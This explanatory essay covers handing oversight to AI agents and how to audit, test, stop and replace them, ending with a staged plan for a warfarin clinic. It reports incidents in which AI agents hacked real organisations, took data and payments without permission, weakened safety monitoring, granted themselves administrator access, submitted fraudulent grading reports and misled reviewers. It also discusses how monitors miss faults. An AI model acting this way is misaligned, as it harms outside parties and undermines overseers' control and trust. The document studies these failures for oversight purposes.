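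Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Another model downloaded user data in bulk from a company and deleted records. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had not covered. A wider search of 481 million found nothing else as serious.

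Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task, and that the company should not have relied so much on what the model said it believed. Its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

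Newer models did better in a simulated version of the worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5, in hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The four incidents found in Anthropic's own search involved seven runs out of 481 million, or about one in 70 million. The two counts use different standards of seriousness, but that could not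 explain a gap this large. Most of the runs Anthropic searched gave a model no occasion to attack anyone, so the low rate is weak evidence of safety.

Anthropic points out that the tests ran without the safeguards that protect its released models, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In its four incidents, it found no sign that the models were hiding what they did, working together or pursuing anything beyond the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes some milder cases with minimal effects, such as Claude wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

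OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents by mid-October 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should do this, then went ahead anyway. An AI that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

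TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Outsiders found some cases before the company disclosed them. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had also weakened the company's safety monitoring in two recent cases.

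These delays weaken any argument from a clean record, because the rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). A company that notices one failure in ten needs ten times as many clean trials to support the same claim. Redwood Research found that agents sometimes wrote up their work so persuasively that AI reviewers accepted cheating, occasionally even when told to look for that kind of cheating.

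Missed failures can also shape the next model. In the hospital-data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discussing OpenAI's agents more generally, argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards it, so training makes that kind of cheating more likely. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

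### A thousand hospitals with one system

An AI that fails no more often than the staff it replaces can still be more dangerous if everybody uses the same one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in their drug ordering on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital fails per day. None fail on 37% of days, and six or more fail on the same day only once every four or five years. When a hospital fails, its neighbours can lend pharmacists or take its patients.

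Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use one system, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere. It works on 999 days out of 1,000, but about once every three years it fails in every hospital on the same day. The average is still one failure a day, but when the system fails, there are no unaffected hospitals nearby to help.

Ordinary software has already failed like this. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The fault was simple, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

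Shared systems also make a safety record look longer than it is. After a year, the 1,000 hospitals have 365,000 days of experience. If none has had a failure, the rule of three seems to put the daily failure rate below about one in 120,000. But if the hospitals can only succeed or fail together, there have been only 365 independent trials, which is enough to put the rate below about 0.8% and no lower. At the true rate of 0.1%, there is a 69% chance of no failures in the first year. A regulator who counted each hospital's days separately would then conclude that the rate was more than 100 times lower than it really is.

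Buying from two suppliers makes it less likely that every hospital fails at once. If each supplier serves 500 hospitals and their faults are unrelated, half the hospitals fail about every 500 days, but all fail together only once in about 2,700 years. AI models from different developers share some of their errors, so the real protection would be smaller. Staggering updates across hospitals also helps, and would have contained much of the CrowdStrike failure.

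None of this helps much if the fault is a bad aim in a model that every hospital uses. All its copies would have that aim, and an agent that was waiting for an opportunity would act when acting everywhere at once worked best, rather than failing on a random day.

### Nobody proves that human staff are trustworthy

Supporters of the handover reply that organisations trust people without proof. No hospital watches a new surgeon through 3 million operations, and some people pass every check and still do terrible things. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid licence and medical certificate locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the airliner into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

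It is a fair reply. If doctors make a fatal error once in 1,000 cases and an AI does so once in 10,000, a hospital that waits for an AI that errs once in a million will lose patients it could have saved. For an AI that reads scans, has no plans and can't act outside its task, comparing failure rates may be enough.

A general agent is harder to compare with an employee. Airlines have about a century's experience of how pilots go wrong, and next year's recruits will be much like this year's. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that its developer discovers only after release. Employees are also restrained by the fear of losing their careers and by the need for sleep. And one dangerous doctor doesn't make the country's other doctors dangerous, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy of it.

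In some respects an AI is easier to check than a person. Anthropic could repeatedly return Mythos 5 to the same moment, change what it saw and watch what it did, which no airline can do with a pilot. Researchers can also look inside a model, though this has given them only weak evidence so far. In the Mythos 5 case, it "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. With better tools, people might one day know more about an AI's aims than about a colleague's.

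Employers usually limit what one person can do alone rather than rely on proof that the person is honest. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, and banks have long made a second employee approve large payments. An organisation could limit an AI agent in the same way, as long as the second approval doesn't come from another copy of the same model, which would not be an independent check.

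## What people would still have to do

If AI takes over monitoring, people will still have to set its aims, make the decisions that a law or an organisation reserves for people, audit the results, stop the system, take over when it fails, and answer to those it affects. Better AI would remove most of the labour from some of these jobs and almost none from others.

### Setting aims

People often discover what they want by looking at a result. If a hospital told an AI agent to shorten waits in its emergency department, the agent could do so by sending patients home sooner, and the managers might realise only then that they also cared how many came back. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use a web-browsing agent, users changed their idea of a correct answer during the task, and some revised the plan after the agent gave its final answer. The researchers therefore expect human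 review to stay important even as models improve.

A better agent could ask about return visits before it started, which would spare the managers a bad month, and it could probably predict most of their other wishes. But predicting what people want doesn't settle whose wishes should take priority when elderly patients need longer stays and other patients need the beds.

People can also lose this job without noticing. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how much computing power agents may use on experiments they choose themselves, and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. A company-wide average can hide such a line of research. If AI leads all the work in one of four lines of research and none in the others, the average is 25%, the same as if it led a quarter of the work in each.

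### Taking reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions that only people may make, and suggest candidates such as approving a costly training run, releasing a model and weakening the oversight of agents. Better AI can't take these decisions away from people, who can choose to keep them even if a machine would decide better. But the human role could become a formality if people approve whatever the AI recommends.

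The researchers would test for this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. They would also have companies report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

The test is hard to run on rare decisions. Suppose a company's board makes a dozen reserved decisions a year and rejects all three flawed proposals planted among them. A board that spots only 37% of flawed proposals would reject all three one time in 20 (0.37³ is about 0.05). If the board rejected 30 out of 30, the company could be fairly confident that it spots at least 90%. Few boards would accept 30 planted proposals in their real meetings, so most of the testing would have to take place in exercises, where directors know they are being watched.

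### Auditing a sample

Auditors check afterwards whether the AI, and any AI that monitors it, works as well as its owners believe. They can't read everything these systems write. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. The agents ran for 88 hours, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what they wrote.

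Suppose auditors read cases at random. If a share b of cases is bad, and a reviewer spots a share s of the bad ones they see, the chance of catching at least one in n reviews is:

1 − (1 − bs)^n

If 0.1% of cases are bad and the reviewer spots half of them, the reviewer will catch one bad case per 2,000 reviews on average. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 reviews. People at Anthropic read about 50 agent transcripts a week. At that rate, 6,000 reviews would take 120 weeks, or more than two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

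More staff would solve this problem. The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many transcripts the agents produce, so 6,000 is enough for a million or a billion. At ten minutes per review, 25 people could finish in a week, which a large AI company could easily afford. But if the fault were rarer, say one case in a million, auditors would need about 6 million reviews, which would take 500 people a year.

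Auditors can find problems much faster by reading transcripts an AI monitor has flagged than by reading transcripts at random. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts are bad, and the monitor flags 2,000, including 800 of the bad ones. Two in every five flagged transcripts are then bad, so an auditor who reads six of them at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad case.

The other 200 bad cases are among the 998,000 transcripts that the monitor passed as clean. Auditors would have to read about 30,000 of those transcripts at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad case, which would take more than 11 years at 50 a week. Someone who reads only flagged transcripts will never see these cases, but will keep finding real problems and may conclude that the monitor is working well.

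### Planting errors

Seeded flaws let auditors measure what a monitor misses without waiting years for real examples, because they know where the flaws are. American airports have long tested human screeners this way. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 review by Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inserts fictional guns and explosives into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Managers check the scores every month and retrain screeners who fall below a target. The TSA may replace an image with a harder one if nearly everyone spots it, and it checks whether frequently missed images are unrealistically difficult.

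Clinical laboratories are another precedent. Pistillo and colleagues note that, alongside patients' samples, American laboratories must test samples whose correct results only the examiners know, or face sanctions. Unlike airport screeners, who don't know which guns are fictional, laboratory staff usually know which samples are the test, so they can take extra care with them.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, proposes a similar test for AI companies. Auditors would plant flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as a code change that secretly lets an intruder in, and measure what share of them gets past both the AI monitors and the people.

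Suppose the company plants 200 flaws. The AI monitor flags 160, automatic filters pass 100 of those on to people, and people recognise 60. The other 140 get through, a miss rate of 70%, give or take about six percentage points. A test of the monitor alone would have shown a miss rate of 20%. The monitor and the human reviewers each lose 40 flaws and the filters lose 60, so the company should probably fix the filters first.

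Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Auditors can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and an agent hiding sabotage would have reason to choose an unfamiliar kind. Somebody also has to track every planted flaw and remove it before it reaches a product.

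The airport tests also show how such a programme can decay. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports sent in no results from the fictional threat images. Some had new X-ray machines that didn't work with the software, so staff had turned the images off for long periods. The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with real prohibited items. When an outside contractor repeated those tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. GAO has since recorded that the TSA acted on its recommendation to collect complete results. An AI company that tests its own reviewers would have much the same reasons as local airport staff to make the tests easy, so an outsider should plant the flaws.

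### Keeping a checker's attention worth paying for

The TSA uses fictional threats partly to keep screeners attentive. People tend to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Planted errors also make it easier to pay people for careful work. In the earlier example, where a careful look costs $5 of effort and the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, the employer had to offer $5,000 for each error caught. If the employer plants errors in another 2% of cases, the checker sees an error about once in 48 cases, and a reward of about $240 is enough. Someone who checks 50 cases a day would then earn a reward about once a day instead of once a month.

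The average cost is still about $5 a case, so planting errors doesn't make careful checking cheaper. But the employer already knows the answer in nearly every case it pays for, so it has few claims to confirm. It could pay only for planted errors, at $250 each, and the checker would still have to look for real ones because they can't tell the two apart. Planting too many errors may teach checkers to see errors in correct answers, so the employer should also count how many correct answers they reject.

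Better AI makes seeded flaws more useful, since it leaves fewer real errors to keep people alert. AI could also write convincing flaws and run most of the audit, but people would still need to plant some flaws themselves and hide the answers from the AI they are testing.

### Stopping a system at machine speed

Pistillo and colleagues propose a second measure for AI companies, the time it takes people to deal with a problem. It adds up the delays from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the fix. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, these delays were 15, 3 and 150 minutes. Nearly 90% of the 168 minutes came after a person had started looking, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

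Many responses are slower. People at Anthropic almost always review a selected transcript within a week of the agent producing it. Forlini reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical".

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 1,000 actions in 168 minutes, and more than 100 in the 18 minutes before a person begins to look. How much harm a person can prevent by stopping it depends on how the harm grows. If the agent is copying 100 patient records a minute, stopping it after 18 minutes instead of 168 protects 15,000 records. If it has released a malicious program that doubles every ten minutes, there are three or four copies after 18 minutes and more than 100,000 after 168. If it deleted the hospital's only copy of a database in the first second, stopping it is too late to prevent the loss, and the hospital needed a backup or a rule that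 a person must approve deletions.

When minutes matter, stopping an AI has to be automatic. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for business customers that reads a model's reasoning and actions and can end a conversation by itself. But the system runs separately from the agent, doesn't approve each action beforehand, and can miss problems. OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

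Automatic stops also create false alarms. If every flag from Anthropic's monitors paused an agent until a person restarted it, people would have to read about 2,000 times as many transcripts as they do now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, describe matching the response to the danger. A system might first slow an agent down, then cut it off from sensitive data, and shut it down only in serious cases. This makes false alarms much less disruptive and leaves people to decide on the few restarts that carry real risk.

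The same report recommends keeping the controls for stopping an agent somewhere the agent can't alter them. It also recommends having ways to undo what the agent has done, since stopping it doesn't reverse the effects. In 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another model then found that earlier agents had left behind material for creating credentials, and used it to give itself administrator access. Anyone who stops an agent therefore also has to find and cancel any access it has created.

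Better AI could take over most of the work that has to happen within minutes. People would still decide when to withdraw a whole system and when it was safe to bring it back. Speed matters less for those decisions than willingness to act, because a faster way to stop a system is little use until someone decides to use it. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the headline of the Axios report.

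### Taking over when the AI fails

An AI company that stops its research agents mostly loses time, but a hospital that stops its drug-ordering AI still has to order drugs for its patients. In May 2021, Ireland's health service shut down its computer systems after a ransomware attack, and hospitals went back to paper. They cancelled many appointments but could keep treating urgent patients because doctors and nurses still knew how to work without the computers.

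To do the same after a handover, a hospital needs staff who can order drugs safely and a recent list of patients and prescriptions that doesn't depend on the AI. It also needs drills. Switching the AI off for one day every three months, about 1% of the year, would show how many orders staff could handle and how long urgent patients waited. Drills may not be enough for new staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI agents may never acquire the basic skills needed to take over, so a hospital would have to teach those skills first.

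Staff are likely to cost the most. Suppose drug ordering took 40 people before the handover and takes ten afterwards. If the AI fails, those ten can handle a quarter of the orders, which is enough only if no more than a quarter are urgent. Keeping ten more people would double that capacity and, at $100,000 each, cost $1 million a year. The hospital would then pay $5 million for each failure it covers if the AI fails once in five years, or $50 million if a better AI fails once in 50.

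Better AI weakens the financial case for keeping reserve staff, although each failure may do more harm because fewer people remember how to manage without it. A hospital can reduce the cost by having the reserve staff audit the AI on ordinary days. Ten hospitals could also share one reserve team, but the team couldn't cover them all if they used the same AI and it broke everywhere on the same day.

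At some point a human fallback stops being realistic. No organisation could hire enough engineers overnight to replace 30,000 agents, and people can't make the adjustments a power grid needs within a fraction of a second. In such cases the best fallback may be simpler software, or a reduced service that people can run. An organisation that has neither can't take the job back, even if it plans to, and should demand the evidence it would want for a permanent handover.

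### Answering to those affected

Patients usually have no part in choosing the AI that changes their treatment. Zhu and Cai point out that such people can bear the consequences of an agent's actions without having given it any authority. They argue that these people need separate ways to learn what happened, challenge it and obtain a remedy.

AI could do much of this work. It could explain a decision at any hour, in the patient's own language, and more patiently than a busy doctor. But nobody gives anything up when a program apologizes. A patient who has been harmed may need compensation or a change in the hospital's rules, and someone with the power to grant those has to hear the complaint. The law may also require a person to respond.

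Handling appeals is a much smaller job than checking every decision. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a year and people appeal 2% of them. At two hours an appeal, the organisation needs about 22 full-time staff. Checking every decision for ten minutes would take more than 90. Better AI should reduce justified complaints, but people will still contest some correct decisions. Complaints are also a poor substitute for auditing, because a patient whose tumour the AI missed doesn't yet know to complain.

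### One clinic, stage by stage

A hypothetical hospital clinic has 4,000 patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. Each patient has a blood test about once a month, and a pharmacist uses the result to decide the dose, which adds up to about 48,000 decisions a year. The hospital wants to hand these decisions to an AI agent.

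Zhu and Cai would give an agent wider powers only where there is evidence that the organisation can detect failures, recover safely and keep suitable human control. The plan below applies that idea. Its thresholds are invented, and a real clinic would have to set its own.

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed to move on | Sign that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in the background | Pharmacists set every dose without seeing the AI's | 3,000 AI doses in a row, none of which independent pharmacists judge dangerous | A dangerous dose restarts the count |
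| Approval | Pharmacists record their own dose, then see the AI's and sign one | In disagreements, independent pharmacists prefer the AI's dose at least half the time; the clinic's checks catch 90 of 100 planted errors | A dangerous dose reaches a patient, or the checks catch fewer than 80 planted errors |
| Limited release | The AI sends small changes to stable patients; pharmacists can cancel them until evening and handle everyone else | 30,000 doses with no serious error; staff stop the AI in a drill and reach every affected patient before the evening dose | Stable patients' blood tests are in the safe range less often, or a stop drill fails |
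| Audit | Pharmacists check a random sample, plant errors, hear complaints and run the clinic by hand one day a month | The same results must continue, with no rise in serious bleeding or strokes | Results worsen, or staff can't run the clinic by hand |

The clinic could collect its 3,000 background doses in a little over three weeks. That could show that the rate of dangerous doses is below about one in 1,000, which is tolerable while a pharmacist signs each dose. Limited release needs stronger evidence because many patients would get a dose that no pharmacist had considered. If two-thirds of the patients are stable, the clinic needs nearly a year to reach 30,000 doses, which could show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

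Counting serious bleeds would reveal a problem with the AI slowly. If 2% of patients normally have a serious bleed each year, the clinic expects 80, but chance alone could produce anything from about 62 to 98. The AI could cause a dozen extra bleeds before the yearly total looked unusual. Blood tests would reveal a problem much sooner, because the clinic gets nearly 1,000 results every week.

The clinic should also repeat the background trial whenever the developer replaces the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that stores information from its work may stop behaving as it did when people approved it, even if the model hasn't been replaced. They recommend monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. This clinic could get the data for that directly from the blood-testing laboratory.

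The hospital could realistically reverse any of these steps because the job is small. At five minutes a dose, setting all 48,000 doses by hand takes 4,000 hours a year, the work of a little over two full-time pharmacists. The hospital can afford to keep them, and in the meantime they can audit and handle the difficult patients. If it later decides to cut those posts, it should treat the cut as another stage of the handover and require separate evidence for it, because afterwards nobody could take over the clinic's dosing again.
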